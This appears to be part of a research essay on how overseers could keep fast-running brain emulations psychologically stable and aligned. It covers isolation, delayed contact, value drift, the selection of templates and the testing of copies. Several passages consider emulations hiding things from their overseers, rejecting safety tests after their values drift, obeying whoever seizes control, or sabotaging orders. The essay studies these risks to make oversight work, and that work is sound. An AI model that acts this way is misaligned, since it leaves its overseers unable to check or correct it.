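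Copies may also fail together. If six unrelated emulations each had an independent 10 per cent chance of breaking down in a given year, the chance of all six doing so would be one in a million. But six copies of one template with the same badly modelled hormone might all become depressed in the same month, leaving nobody well enough to look after the others or call the overseers.

Emulations of other people bring different memories, tastes and weaknesses. They can surprise, teach and disagree with each other, which makes them better at correcting each other. They can also quarrel, fall out of love or stop speaking to each other for long periods of subjective time. Each is a person who needs the same safeguards, so overseers who supply a friend for one emulation's benefit must also attend to the friend's loneliness.

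Hanson's argument that intelligent AI characters would take too much computation no longer holds for characters who mainly talk. He assumed that when emulations arrived, other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human abilities, but language models already hold fluent conversations. A model with 100 billion active parameters does roughly 200 billion operations for each fragment of a word, or about 10¹² a second at an ordinary talking pace. That is about 1/30,000 of the lowest estimate for a brain. Speed is still a difficulty, since at *s* = 1,000 the model would have to produce several thousand fragments a second in one conversation, and each fragment depends on the one before.

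It is unclear whether AI companions would be good for an emulation. Developers often train the underlying models to please users, and a companion who agrees with everything would not help an emulation that has begun to believe something strange. If the emulation's job is to decide which AI systems are safe, thirty subjective years of friendship with one might also make its judgement less independent. AI characters could reasonably fill the cafés and run the shops, while emulations of other people serve as close friends, but this proposal is supported only by argument, without empirical evidence.

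### Closed groups and shared beliefs

The calculation about six unrelated emulations assumed that they would break down independently. People who live together influence each other, so the risk of a joint failure is higher than calculated. Psychiatrists have long described cases in which one person develops a delusion and a close companion, often a relative living with them in isolation, comes to share it. Separating the two sometimes cures the companion. Emulations that never leave their virtual world would be separated only if somebody outside arranged it.

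Groupthink is a milder and probably more common problem. Members of a close team stop voicing doubts because they value agreement, and each then takes the others' silence as support. A team of emulations could decide that the overseers were fools, or that a safety test was unnecessary, without any member being ill. The teams Hanson describes look particularly vulnerable, because their members socialise mostly with each other and, in his account, newly copied teams quickly develop distinct cultures.

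In the chamber experiment by Shved and colleagues, five of the six crew members moved closer together in their goals within two weeks, while the sixth moved further from the group. The researchers reasonably interpret this as growing cohesion, which helped the crew support each other. But it was also a change in values, and it left the sixth member more isolated. Company may protect an emulation from acute breakdown while also speeding up its value drift.

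A larger group helps protect dissenters from isolation. Someone who falls out with the other five members of a group of six has nobody left, but in a group of 60 they can probably find a few friends who agree with them. The computing bill rises in proportion to the number of members, so a large group is affordable only if most of them have useful work to do.

A group's variety matters more than its size, since 60 copies of one mathematician would have similar blind spots. Hanson expects work teams to consist of people who are similar in age and background but differ in thinking style and sources of information. He is describing what makes teams productive, but the differences also suit safety. The similarities may not, because people who resemble each other get on well partly by not challenging each other's assumptions.

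Overseers could also run several separate groups and later exchange members between them. A newcomer would notice habits and beliefs that the rest of the group had stopped noticing. This test would require few resources, but it would miss any drift shared by all the groups. Groups that lived at the same speed, did the same work and heard equally little from biological people might well change in the same direction.

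### Whether the emulation should know

An overseer might want to hide the simulation from the emulation. An emulation that wakes in an ordinary bedroom, goes to an ordinary office and meets seemingly ordinary friends never has to cope with knowing that it is a program. *Replication Ethics* (Kent, 2019) considers a life of this kind in a thought experiment about whether living the same life many times has more value than living it once. Kent grants that a human life in isolation might be miserable, so he adds a simulated environment in which the emulation seems to meet many other people.

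Kent then raises two objections to this solution. It may be impossible to simulate the experience of other people without simulating the people themselves, and a life so deceived may have no value, whatever the emulation believes about it. He avoids both objections by supposing that the computer runs a community of interacting emulations. The first objection is weaker for small talk now that language models can manage it, but it still has force for a marriage. If only a person could convincingly play a spouse for forty years, the overseers would be creating a person just to fill that role.

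Concealment would also be hard to maintain for a working emulation. The template presumably agreed to the scan, and the emulation would remember doing so. An emulation at *s* = 1,000 that reads real news would see one day's headlines for 2.7 subjective years, unless the overseers invented the rest. With an illustrative 1 per cent chance of finding convincing evidence each subjective year, the emulation would have a 63 per cent chance of finding some within a subjective century, which takes five weeks at that speed. A clever researcher with time to think might have a higher chance.

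Discovering the deception would probably do more damage than being told the truth at the start. The emulation would learn that its work, friends and memories since the scan were not what it had thought, and that the people responsible had lied about them. Some adults who learn late in life that they were adopted describe a lasting loss of trust in their families, and this deception would be much larger. The overseers would suffer too, because they rely on the emulation to report honestly when something feels wrong. Nobody has direct evidence on a deception of this scale, so the case against it rests on argument and a loose analogy.

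There is better reason to think that an emulation could be content while knowing the truth. The sailors in the trial by Abbott and colleagues stayed quite aware of the ship around them, but those in the scent group felt better after their sessions. Rodley (2025), in a thesis that builds on the philosopher David Chalmers's book *Reality+*, argues that a fully immersive virtual society could be good for its citizens even if they know it is simulated.

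Virtual surroundings may cause distress even when an emulation knows they are virtual. *Virtual Reality Images of the Home Are Useful for Patients* describes four Japanese palliative care patients who saw familiar people or places through a headset while talking by telephone. They felt safer and closer to their families, but the realism also worsened some of the loneliness of separation. A perfect copy of an emulation's old kitchen might have the same effect, so overseers might do better to let the emulation choose a new house.

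Hanson describes a limited kind of deception that is easier to defend. His emulations know that they live in virtual reality and agree to sometimes enter simulated situations that they can't tell from real ones at the time. Anyone in an unusual situation then suspects a test, which Hanson thinks will make them especially loyal and reliable. Their prior consent makes the practice fairer, but the suspicion could still lead an emulation to treat a real emergency as an exercise, or to behave well only when circumstances look odd.

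The emulation should also know which of its companions are people. Hanson expects that emulations will usually be able to verify the identity of those they deal with, and this seems worth guaranteeing. Someone can enjoy swimming in a lake they know is simulated, but finding out after thirty years that a close friend was a script would be much harder to get over.

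## Keeping fast emulations in step with human society

Companions running at the same speed can keep an emulation from becoming lonely, but the whole group may drift away from the rest of humanity. Synchronization, meaning periodic contact with biological people at human pace, is supposed to prevent this, but the difference in speed makes it difficult. At a speedup of *s* = 1,000, an emulation waits nearly 17 subjective hours for a reply that takes a person one minute, six weeks for one that takes an hour, and eleven months if the person sleeps on the question for eight hours. To see a human friend once a subjective month, the emulation would need a meeting about every 44 minutes of calendar time, day and night.

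### What contact costs in speed

To hold a conversation, the overseers have to slow the emulation to human speed. Suppose it lives *T* subjective hours and spends a fraction *f* of them at that speed. The slow part takes *fT* calendar hours, and the fast part takes (1 − *f*)*T*/*s*. Dividing the subjective total by the calendar total gives:

average speed-up = 1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*)

The average cannot exceed 1/*f*, however large *s* becomes. Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law, which describes how the part of a program that can't be sped up limits the speed of the whole program.

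| Time spent at human speed | *f* | Average at *s* = 100 | Average at *s* = 1,000 | Average at *s* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 hours a day | 10% | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 3.7 days a year | 1% | 50 | 91 | 99 |
| An hour a week | 0.6% | 63 | 144 | 165 |
| An hour a month | 0.14% | 88 | 422 | 681 |

At *s* = 1,000, an hour of talk a month more than halves the emulation's average speed, because that hour takes longer than the 44 minutes in which the emulation lives the rest of the month. Even an hour a week is a modest allowance. *Social support from different sources and its relationship with stress* reports that crews in NASA's 45-day simulated missions had a private family conference every week.

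This is a serious problem for any plan that needs both speed and human contact. Ten researchers running at *s* = 1,000 would put in 10,000 researcher-years per calendar year if they never slowed down, but only about 910 with *f* = 1% and 99 with *f* = 10%. Wyeth (2025), in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, imagines emulations doing alignment research at 100 times the present speed. At *s* = 1,000, that would leave them about 13 minutes of each subjective day for human company.

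Overseers can make up some of the loss by running more emulations. Slowing one emulation frees computing power for another, although Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, notes that the slower one still needs as much memory as before. At *f* = 10%, about 1,000 researchers could do the work of ten who never slowed down. This only works for research that can be divided among many researchers. A project that needs fifty years of consecutive thought would still take five calendar years.

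Running more copies doesn't reduce the human labour either. At *f* = 10%, 10,000 researcher-years include 1,000 years of contact, or nearly nine million hours. If every meeting were one to one, this would take about 4,400 people working full time.

Overseers might instead set the schedule in calendar time, with a one-hour meeting each day. The average speed-up would stay as high as 958, but only because the emulation would have hardly any contact: it would experience 2.6 years between meetings.

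### Meetings, sabbaticals and letters

Running emulations at human speed all the time avoids the problem. They would keep some advantages over biological workers, since overseers could still copy and save them, but ten emulations would do only about as much as ten people. Human speed might suit an emulation whose job is to check what the fast ones have been doing.

Slowing an emulation down for meetings preserves tone of voice, jokes and interruptions, but the friendship would be strange for the biological people. If a dozen of them took turns at meetings held once a month in the emulation's time, each would see it about once a calendar day and find it a year older every time.

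A sabbatical puts the same contact into one long stretch. An emulation that spent one subjective year in ten at human speed and the rest at *s* = 1,000 would take a calendar year over its sabbatical and just over three days over the other nine years. During the sabbatical it could hold an ordinary job, have neighbours and deal with any conflicts with them, which seems a better way to absorb a society's norms than an hour of conversation. But its colleagues would have to slow down too, because at *s* = 1,000 they would experience a week's absence as 19 years.

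Emulations might also resist slowing down. Hanson expects their speeds to cluster at levels that differ by a factor of about eight, and these levels to become social classes with the fastest at the top. A sabbatical would then mean a temporary loss of status as well as a long separation.

An emulation that communicates by letter doesn't have to slow down, because it can work while it waits for a reply. But its letters can overload human readers. If an emulation at *s* = 1,000 writes one 400-word page each subjective day, a new page arrives every 86 seconds, slightly faster than most people can read it. Somebody therefore has to choose which pages the humans see, and if the emulation chooses, the overseers depend on the judgement they are trying to check.

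### How isolated crews cope with delayed replies

Space agencies have studied delayed communication because a message to Mars can take up to 22 minutes. *Assessment of the State of Communication Delay Research* (Karasinski, Landon and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 years of this work for NASA and coded 52 experiments, but only 15 were both relevant to spaceflight and focused on the effects of delay. None of the coded literature measured how connected crews felt to their families.

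Kintz and Palinkas, in *Communication delays impact behavior and performance aboard the International Space Station*, describe a small study of three astronauts and 18 support staff, who carried out ten tasks, four of them with a 50-second one-way delay. Karasinski and colleagues report that the crew rated their well-being and communication quality lower during delayed tasks, and connected the delays with stress and frustration.

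Delay also makes work harder for mission controllers, the nearest equivalent of an emulation's overseers. Diamond, Leon and de León (2025) imposed a 20-minute one-way delay during part of a 21-day simulated mission, described in *Mars Mission Communication Delays and Impact on Mission Controller Performance*. Controllers finished every task when there was no delay, but left a sixth of the delayed tasks incomplete, including a third of those in which something had gone wrong. They made errors on six task forms with the delay and on one without it. In another experiment that Karasinski and colleagues cover, controllers said that delay made it harder to assert themselves over the crew.

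Longer delays are not always worse. In field trials of simulated Mars exploration, there was little or no reported difference between delays of five and ten minutes. Support staff were more frantic with the five-minute delay because they still hoped to influence the work as it happened. With the ten-minute delay, they gave up on this and became more measured.

The most useful results for emulations come from long missions. Supolkina, Yusupova and colleagues (2021), in *External Communication of Autonomous Crews Under Simulation of Interplanetary Missions*, followed three women and three men through 120 days of isolation in Moscow. The crew could telephone mission control without delay in the first and last ten days, but in between, every message took five minutes each way. They made 320 calls totalling 11 hours in the first ten days, and only 34 calls totalling 77 minutes in the last ten.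 Their weekly video messages also fell from 200 to fewer than 120, and they mentioned problems and made requests less often.

Some of this was competence, since people ask fewer questions once they know how a new habitat works. But Supolkina and colleagues also interpret it as "detachment", a pattern they had seen in Mars-500, an earlier and longer simulation in the same chambers. According to *Progressive Adaptation in Physical Activity and Neuromuscular Performance during 520d Confinement*, six men spent 520 days there and could communicate with the outside only by email and video messages, which took up to 20 minutes to arrive. The crew told mission control less about their problems and made more decisions based on their own knowledge, values and goals. Each side began to act on assumptions about what the other wanted, and both became dissatisfied and mistrustful, especially around a simulated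 loss of all contact.

Each crew had only six members, and no comparison crew lived in the same chambers without a delay, so isolation, boredom and delay may all have contributed. Still, the Mars-500 crew's decisions came to depend more on the group's own values, even though the crew had trained for the mission and knew they would be home in under two years.

The latest long mission seems to have gone better. NASA's *CHAPEA Mission 2 Crew Reflects After 378 Days on Simulated Mars* describes four volunteers who left a simulated Mars habitat in Houston on 31 October 2026, after 378 days with communication delays of up to 22 minutes each way. Email was their only contact with family and friends, and they lost even that during a two-week blackout, according to Texas Public Radio's *They spent more than a year inside a NASA hangar in Houston* (2026). One volunteer received over 4,000 emails, or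 more than ten a day. Another, Ellen Ellis, told NASA that on most days she didn't feel isolated, because she relied on her three teammates. This is one volunteer's account, not a measurement, and a crew that had become detached from people outside would probably say the same as a healthy one.

### From minutes to years

Upasani, Mosonyi and colleagues (2025) warn in *Communication Delays in Cislunar Space* that results from Mars-like delays cannot be applied directly to the 4- to 12-second delays they expect on lunar missions. The gap between crews and emulations is much larger than the gap between those two kinds of mission. *Investigating the Impact of Communication Delay on Mission Control*, a 2024 MIT thesis, drew on studies with delays from seconds to 20 minutes. A 20-minute delay each way means a 40-minute wait for an answer. At *s* = 1,000, an emulation would experience the same wait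 if a person replied in 2.4 seconds. The crew studies apply most directly when the speed-up is about 40 and the person answers within a minute.

The loss of influence probably carries over to higher speeds. The crews made their own decisions because they couldn't get an answer in time, and an emulation that has to wait eleven months has even more reason to do so. The East India Company is a looser comparison. In the eighteenth century, letters between London and Calcutta took around half a year each way, and the company's directors sometimes learned of wars only after their own officials had begun them. An emulation at *s* = 1,000 would wait about a year, as long as that round trip, if its overseers took nine hours to reply.

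The frustration may not carry over to much longer delays. People find a 50-second pause in a conversation irritating, but they don't sit waiting for a letter that will take a year. An emulation might feel calm about its overseers because it had stopped expecting anything from them, but that would make supervision worse.

No crew study reproduces the difference in ageing between a fast emulation and its family. The Mars-500 crew and their families all aged 520 days during the mission, whereas an emulation running at *s* = 1,000 would live through 520 subjective days while its family aged about half a day. After another ten subjective years, its seven-year-old daughter would be less than four days older and might still be telling it about the same week at school.

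### What contact can correct

Facts are the easiest thing for fast emulations to keep up with, because the outside world changes so little in one of their subjective years that a short daily bulletin would cover it. Forgetting how ordinary life works would be a larger problem, but familiar virtual surroundings might help without the emulations having to run more slowly.

Norms are harder to convey. Overseers can send written rules, but people learn most of what counts as rude, cruel or reckless from the small reactions they get from others hundreds of times a week. A monthly meeting provides very few of these reactions, so the emulation would get most of them from its fast colleagues.

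Contact might preserve an emulation's affection for particular people, which would give it a reason to care what happens in human society. Interviews by Karasinski and colleagues give this some support. Crew members treasured recordings of their families' voices, and relationships formed before a mission reduced friction between crew and ground throughout it. But the missions in their review lasted months, and nobody knows whether a friendship could survive on one hour a month for a century.

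Talking with humans won't correct some failures, such as a badly modelled hormone. If experience itself makes minds inflexible, as Hanson suggested, conversation won't help either, and will add slightly to the emulation's experience. It is also a poor way to detect concealment, because an emulation at *s* = 1,000 can spend a subjective month preparing for each hour with its overseers, while they have 44 minutes. Over many meetings, the overseers' opinions might change more than the emulation's.

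### Comparison with the living original

Wyeth thinks a typical emulation would care at least a little about the person it was made from, and that an emulation of the right person could be almost perfectly aligned with her. He concedes that someone could probably break this alignment by running the emulation 10,000 times faster than everything else until it went insane, but he believes that "basically competent schemes" avoid the danger. He gives no argument for this, and designing such a scheme is the problem to be solved.

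Wyeth's worry about drift applies even to a sane emulation. Once the emulation's experiences differ from the original person's, it would have to keep studying her to continue understanding her goals. He suspects that without such measures, near-perfect alignment would eventually decay into the weaker kind, or something worse.

An emulation that studied the original would continue to know what she wants, but it might not continue to want the same things. A good biographer can similarly predict what their subject would have done and still disapprove of it. Wyeth's argument therefore works best for an emulation that already wants to act on the original's behalf and needs to know how.

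Overseers could also measure drift by regularly comparing the emulation with the original person. Both might judge the same moral dilemmas, rank the same research projects and decide whom to trust with a secret. The original would also need to answer the questions twice, some weeks apart, because people are inconsistent. If the emulation disagreed with her much more often than she disagreed with herself, the overseers would know that something had changed, though not whether it had changed for the worse. Nobody has designed such a test. An emulation that remembered the original well might also answer as she would instead of saying what it now thought.

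The person who was scanned may not be alive to compare with the fast emulation. Sotala and Valpola note in *Coalescing Minds* (2012) that most of the scanning methods researchers consider viable involve cutting up the brain. Overseers could instead start a second copy from the same saved state and run it at human speed, in regular contact with biological people. If the fast copy ran at 1,000 times human speed, this reference copy would add only a thousandth to its computing bill. Both copies would share any fault in the brain model, so the comparison would miss problems that affected them equally. But overseers could learn a good deal about how the extra centuries of experience had affected the fast copy.

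### Merging fast and slow copies

A more radical use for the slow copy would be to give its memories to the fast one, which would then remember a life among people without having slowed down to live it. Sotala and Valpola describe procedures for joining minds that range from copying some memories to fusing two people completely. They propose pooling the memories of several streams of thought by combining the synaptic changes that each has produced, since brains store memories largely as changes in the strength of synapses. Once a computer is running both brains, they argue, connecting them becomes a problem of computer science rather than biology.

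Copies made from one saved state should be easier to merge than emulations of different people, because every synapse in one copy initially has a counterpart in the other. Software could compare both copies with the saved state, identify what had changed in each, and add the slow copy's changes to the fast one. If this worked and took no time, ten slow copies living different lives at human speed could give a copy running 1,000 times faster memories of human contact equal to about 1 per cent of its own experience. If the fast copy instead slowed to human speed for that much contact, its average speed would fall from 1,000 times human speed to 91 times.

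There are good reasons to doubt that merging the fast and slow copies would work. The same synapse takes part in many memories, and the two copies may have changed it in opposite directions. After one calendar month, the fast copy has 83 years of changes, so the slow copy's memories might no longer make sense in the brain that received them. Sotala and Valpola say that nobody knows what kind of merging would leave the merged mind sane and functional. They also expect a brain to need at least days, and probably months or years, to integrate with an artificial extension, because each has to learn what the other's signals mean. The wait would matter less to a fast emulation, which lives a year in under nine hours.

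To correct a fast copy's drifted values, synchronization would also have to transfer preferences, which Sotala and Valpola partly hope to avoid. They suggest that people might share memories and skills without passing on all their desires and preferences, but such a transfer would update the fast copy's knowledge and leave its values unchanged. If preferences did transfer, the merged mind might hold contradictory ones or, they warn, develop entirely new ones that nobody could anticipate. A merge could just as easily pass the fast copy's drift to the slow one, so overseers would be wise to try it on a spare copy. No experiment has come close to testing such a merge. Sotala and Valpola cite animal and human evidence that brains can adapt to new sources of signals, but this falls far short of showing that a person could absorb a year of someone else's experience.

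### Who should adjust

Suppose an emulation has spent fifty subjective years on AI safety and now considers one of its overseers' most important tests worthless. It may have drifted or learned something, but its manner wouldn't show which, because either way it would be confident, fluent and impatient with people who hadn't done the work.

In the discussion under Wyeth's post, a commenter predicted that a fast copy's values would quickly diverge from his own. Wyeth answered that people usually endorse the way their values change. The commenter replied that this is mostly a tautology, because people judge the change by the values they end up with. He could imagine that after hundreds of years he would become someone he would now find horrifying. Wyeth thought that values become much more stable after childhood, which is plausible for the few decades of a normal adult life. But the commenter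 is right that an emulation's approval of its own changed values is weak evidence that the change was good.

The original person's disapproval doesn't settle whether a change in the emulation's values is degradation, either. If someone had scanned a kindly slaveholder in 1800 and the emulation had concluded after decades of thought that slavery was evil, the original might have called that drift. A rule requiring the emulation to return to its starting values would have undone this moral improvement.

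Some disagreements are easier to settle because they concern facts. If the emulation says the test misses a certain kind of fault, it can build an example for the overseers to check. For disagreements about values, overseers could start a fresh copy of the template and give it the older emulation's arguments without the fifty years of experience. If the fresh copy heard the objections too and still came to agree, this would be only weak evidence that the older emulation had learned something, because it has had decades to discover what persuades a mind like its own. A failure to persuade would also be ambiguous, since people learn some things, such as what it is like to bring up a child, mainly by living through them.

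If the overseers wrongly hold out against the emulation, they lose a good idea for a while. Wrongly giving way is worse, because they may hand important decisions to a mind that no longer cares about them. It therefore seems reasonable for the overseers to keep control of irreversible decisions until the emulation has made its case in a form they can check. They should also slow it down while they think. At a thousand times human speed, the emulation would experience a month of meetings as 83 years and would probably lose patience with them.

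## Choosing and testing the person to be emulated

Suitable surroundings and human contact may keep an emulation healthy once it is running. Overseers could also improve its chances by choosing a person who is unlikely to break down. Employers try to do this too, but a hospital that hires a surgeon with a hidden tendency to paranoia has only one such surgeon, while overseers who emulated him might have a million. An event that triggered paranoia in one copy could trigger it in all the others.

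### Whom to upload first

*Uploading Brain into Computer* (Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy, 2018) proposes criteria for choosing the first person to be emulated, drawing on the selection of astronauts, judges, DNA donors and the first patients to receive animal tissue. Even a perfect choice would determine only the copies' initial state, because copies change with experience.

The proposed safeguards would limit candidates to volunteers aged 21 to 65. The lower limit is the highest age of majority in the world, and the upper limit comes from a rule for pilots. The safeguards would exclude anyone with a serious brain injury, dementia, a conviction for violent crime, or a diagnosis such as schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or antisocial personality disorder. They would also exclude members of the research team and their families, who might feel pressure to volunteer.

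The ideal candidate is friendly, charitable, averse to conflict and hopeful about humanity, and has been happy for a long time. Feygin and colleagues describe the candidate's values using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten types. They want somebody who cares about the welfare of all people (universalism) and of those close to them (benevolence), and who has little interest in power or tradition. They also favour achievement, self-direction and stimulation, because people with these values tend to be more satisfied with their lives.

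Selection would start with wide advertising and a short questionnaire. Candidates would then take a long series of tests, made slightly tedious on purpose to put off the half-hearted. A small group would then live with each other and the researchers for as long as the project could afford. This stage, which Feygin and colleagues compare to astronaut training, would show how candidates behave when they aren't trying to impress anybody and give them time to withdraw. By comparison, finalists in NASA's 2021 selection had a 3.5-hour psychiatric and psychological examination, six hours of psychological tests and two days of observed exercises.

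Some of these criteria are hard to satisfy together. A passive person who dislikes conflict is unlikely to be the one who most values novelty and independent thought. Feygin and colleagues also want the first upload to have experience in AI research, and would prefer to upload a whole team of AI safety researchers. That is a small field to recruit from, especially after excluding the project's own staff.

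### What screening has predicted

*Psychological Screening for Exceptional Environments* distinguishes "selecting out" people with mental illness or known risk factors from "selecting in" those likely to perform best. NASA does the two separately. It calls selection its most important countermeasure against behavioural problems, but the evidence for selecting in is much weaker than that claim suggests.

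The largest study discussed here followed 657 American men who wintered in Antarctica between 1963 and 1974. Psychologists assessed them beforehand. At the end of the winter, colleagues and supervisors rated their performance, and the men reported their own symptoms of depression. In *Predictors of Behavior and Performance in Extreme Environments*, Palinkas, Gunderson and colleagues combined the men's backgrounds, personalities and social needs with the characteristics of their stations. Together these explained only 9 to 17 per cent of the variation in performance, a correlation of 0.30 to 0.41 between predicted and actual results. If both followed a bell curve, a man predicted to be in the better half would have a 60 to 63 per cent chance of being there.

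That figure may be too high, because the researchers fitted their formula to the same men whose performance it was supposed to predict. It may also be too low, because Navy psychologists had already passed all 657 as fit to go, and differences are harder to predict among people who have all passed the same screening.

In a second paper on these men, *Behavior and Performance on Long-Duration Spaceflights*, Palinkas and colleagues conclude that "few, if any" traits are useful predictors. No trait had a standardised coefficient (its separate contribution to the prediction, on a scale similar to a correlation) much above 0.2. They also describe 119 men and women who wintered in 1989. Among them, personality and coping style were associated with depression measured at the same time. But of everything measured before departure, only existing symptoms of depression independently predicted depression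 late in the winter.

The situation seems to matter at least as much as the person. In a study of only three South Pole crews, one that split into cliques was more tense, depressed and angry than one with a single large core group. An emulation of the same person might therefore do well in one virtual office and badly in another.

Rose (1994), in *Psychological Predictors of Astronaut Effectiveness*, compared the personalities of 65 NASA astronauts with ratings of their work. The more effective astronauts tended to be agreeable, patient, modest, less open to new ideas, and more "subordinate and gullible". Impatient or irritable people appeared at every level of effectiveness, but people with very little of these traits appeared only among the most effective, so only low scores on these traits were informative. An earlier study, *Assessments of Astronaut Effectiveness*, found such ratings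 by peers and supervisors reliable, though agreement among raters could reflect how pleasant an astronaut was to work with rather than how effective they were.

Other results for astronauts are about who gets chosen. Mittelstädt, Pecena and colleagues (2016), in *Psychometric personality differences between candidates in astronaut selection*, found that scores for achievement and vitality correlated at 0.19 and 0.18 with the final interview panel's rating. These correlations reflect the panel's preferences and don't measure how candidates would have coped in space. The most consistent finding across isolated groups is that people low in neuroticism, the tendency to worry and become upset, do better. *Personality matters in extremely demanding environments* reports this from several studies, along with mixed results for extraversion.

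Submariners would be a useful comparison, but there is little data to test their screening against. Navies screen them before a patrol but rarely assess them during it, according to *Psychological monitoring in isolated, confined, and extreme environments* (2026). The National Academies complained that NASA restricted access to astronauts' psychological test data, which left most of the relevant knowledge anecdotal.

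People who pass psychological screening can still develop problems. A substantial minority of people who winter in Antarctica have clinically significant mood problems. The Institute of Medicine's *Safe Passage* (2001) repeats a report that three Soviet space missions ended early partly for psychological reasons. Scientific American's *Mental Health in Outer Space* describes an astronaut who later faced a criminal trial and had reportedly been diagnosed with brief psychotic disorder and major depression. NASA accepts in *Risk of Adverse Cognitive or Behavioral Changes and Psychiatric Disorders* that problems remain possible even with excellent selection.

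On this evidence, the criteria of Feygin and colleagues vary a good deal in quality:

| Criterion | Why Feygin and colleagues want it | Evidence that it predicts stability |
|---|---|---|
| No serious mental illness or brain injury | Normal brain function | Fairly good: earlier depression predicted later depression in Antarctica |
| Lasting well-being | A contented emulation | Indirect: it overlaps with low neuroticism |
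| Age 21 to 65 | Legal maturity and mental fitness | Little for these particular limits |
| Achievement and stimulation | These values go with satisfaction in ordinary life | Doubtful: winterers with a high need for achievement were harder to get along with |
| Strong interest in relationships | Kind treatment of others | Unfavourable: a low desire for affection went with better performance |
| Universalism and benevolence | Honesty and social justice | None: these are reasons to approve of someone's values |
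| Long trial of living together | Seeing natural behaviour | Plausible, but nobody has measured how well it would predict |

The age limits need more thought because schizophrenia and bipolar disorder often first appear in a person's twenties. A healthy 21-year-old may soon develop one of them, and so might a faithful emulation. A healthy 45-year-old is less likely to. The older person has used up more of whatever lifespan a mind has, but this matters little if Hanson's guess of several centuries is right. An emulation running at *s* = 1,000 would live through the extra 24 years in about nine calendar days.

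### Testing copies before they start work

Overseers could scan a candidate, start many copies from the saved state and expose each to difficult conditions to see how often the person breaks down. One copy might lose its link to the outside world for a month. Another might have its best friend leave, or be ordered to do something wrong. If enough copies coped, the overseers would start the working copies from the original saved state, so that none of them remembered the tests. The testing could pose a serious moral problem, because every failed test would be a person's breakdown.

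The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) proposed a harsh test of ability. Employers would create a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death incentives, see what they achieved, and then threaten later copies with pain if they did less. Peter McCluskey objected in a comment that the results would only be reliable if an emulation's tasks stayed much the same for long periods of subjective time. An owner who checked once a calendar day would see an ordinary emulated worker every three or four subjective years, which McCluskey compared to supervising sailors on the longest voyages of past centuries. His objection also applies to tests of sanity, since a month of artificial stress may be very different from the twentieth year of a real job.

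Even an ideal test leaves considerable risk. Suppose each copy has a chance *p* of breaking down in a subjective year, and *n* copies run independently for one such year each. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives about 3/*n* as the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean result.

| One-year runs without a failure | Highest yearly failure rate, with 95% confidence | Failures this allows each year among a million copies |
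|---|---|---|
| 36 | 8% | 80,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true failure rate might be zero, but the test can't show that. With 3,000 failures in a subjective year and *s* = 1,000, the overseers would face nearly six failures a minute. Even after a perfect test, they would need an automatic way to notice and stop failing copies.

Testing more candidates makes it more likely that some will pass by luck. If 100 templates each had a yearly failure rate of 0.3 per cent, about five would complete 1,000 one-year runs without a failure. Overseers who picked one of those five should test it again with new copies before trusting the result.

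One-year tests also provide no data on year fifty. If the yearly rate stayed at 0.3 per cent, 14 per cent of copies would break down within fifty years, but the rate might rise as experience accumulated. Overseers would have to run some copies for the full fifty years, which would take 18 calendar days at *s* = 1,000. A thousand such runs would use 50,000 subjective years of computing, a thousandth of what a million copies would use over the same period. If the copies had to spend 1 per cent of their subjective time at human speed for contact with biological people, the test would take between six and seven months.

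Overseers could also start a test group earlier than the working copies and keep it some decades ahead. Hanson expects emulations to learn what their own future will be like by watching older copies in the same job, and overseers could learn from those older copies in the same way. The researcher Carl Shulman has proposed repeatedly returning emulations to trusted saved states, which would make long tests less necessary because no copy would have to live beyond the tested period.

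All these calculations assume that the runs are independent, which is hard to arrange. If a thousand copies start from one saved state and receive the same inputs, and the software adds no random variation, they will all live the same year and the overseers will have only one result. Small differences in what the copies saw would make the runs diverge, but might not affect whether they broke down.

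If the overseers run 50 copies in each of 20 scenarios, and all the copies in a scenario either cope or fail together, the thousand runs count as only 20 independent tests. Twenty tests without a failure put the failure rate below 14 per cent, whereas a thousand independent ones would put it below 0.3 per cent. Even the 14 per cent figure assumes that the scenarios are typical of real work. If the template can't cope with a bereavement and none of the scenarios includes one, more copies won't reveal the problem. Overseers should therefore vary colleagues, tasks, starting states and misfortunes before they increase the number of copies.

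They also have to recognise a failure when it happens. Monthly questionnaires in Antarctica can miss acute episodes that end before the next assessment. A copy could likewise suffer badly for two weeks between inspections and look well at the end of the year. Cases of value drift are even harder to count because they may show no signs at all.

### What selection may favour by accident

An obedient person chosen for emulation would pass many tests easily. In his review of Hanson's book for Econlib, Caplan argued that emulations would mostly be copies of the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who serve their employers without complaint. His economic reason, given in *Robin's Turing Test* on Bet On It, is that owners of docile slaves don't have to spend resources frightening them into compliance. Caplan doubts that emulations would be conscious, and thinks docile ones would pose no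 serious threat to humanity.

Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that emulations might be somewhat more submissive than today's workers, but that extreme submission is implausible. He thinks emulations are best compared with the few hundred most productive people alive, whom nobody motivates with threats of pain. After reviewing research on slavery, he wrote in *Caplan Debate Status* that he still couldn't find a rationale for such docile, robot-like emulations. Both men argue from theory and analogy, but Caplan is right that the analysis depends on which people get emulated and that no standard theory predicts this (quoted in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*).

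Docility much milder than Caplan describes would still be a problem for safety work. The astronauts whom Rose's raters preferred were somewhat subordinate and gullible, and Feygin and colleagues ask for someone passive. A researcher like that might notice that a safety test was unsound and say nothing. They would also likely obey whoever took control of the computers, and an argument that fooled one copy would probably fool the rest.

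Defiance is also unsafe, since a confident template might ignore its overseers whenever it disagreed with them. Overseers could give test copies a range of orders, from sensible to plainly wrong, all of which would have to look real. They could then look for a template whose copies object openly to the bad orders without sabotaging the other orders.

Selection might also favour emotional coldness. In the Antarctic study, 63 per cent of the men had more symptoms late in the winter than early on, while 28 per cent had fewer. Those who improved had less need to include others, to be included or to express affection. A project that wanted copies to survive isolation might therefore choose people with little need for others. But an emulation of such a person would have little reason to stay attached to human society, and regular meetings with old friends would do less to keep its values stable.

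People who need little affection may still care about others, and some good doctors are rather solitary. But a winter crew has to live with whatever company it gets, while overseers can give an emulation colleagues it likes. It seems better to choose a warm person and provide company than to choose a cold person to avoid having to provide it. Nobody has tested whether this would work over decades.

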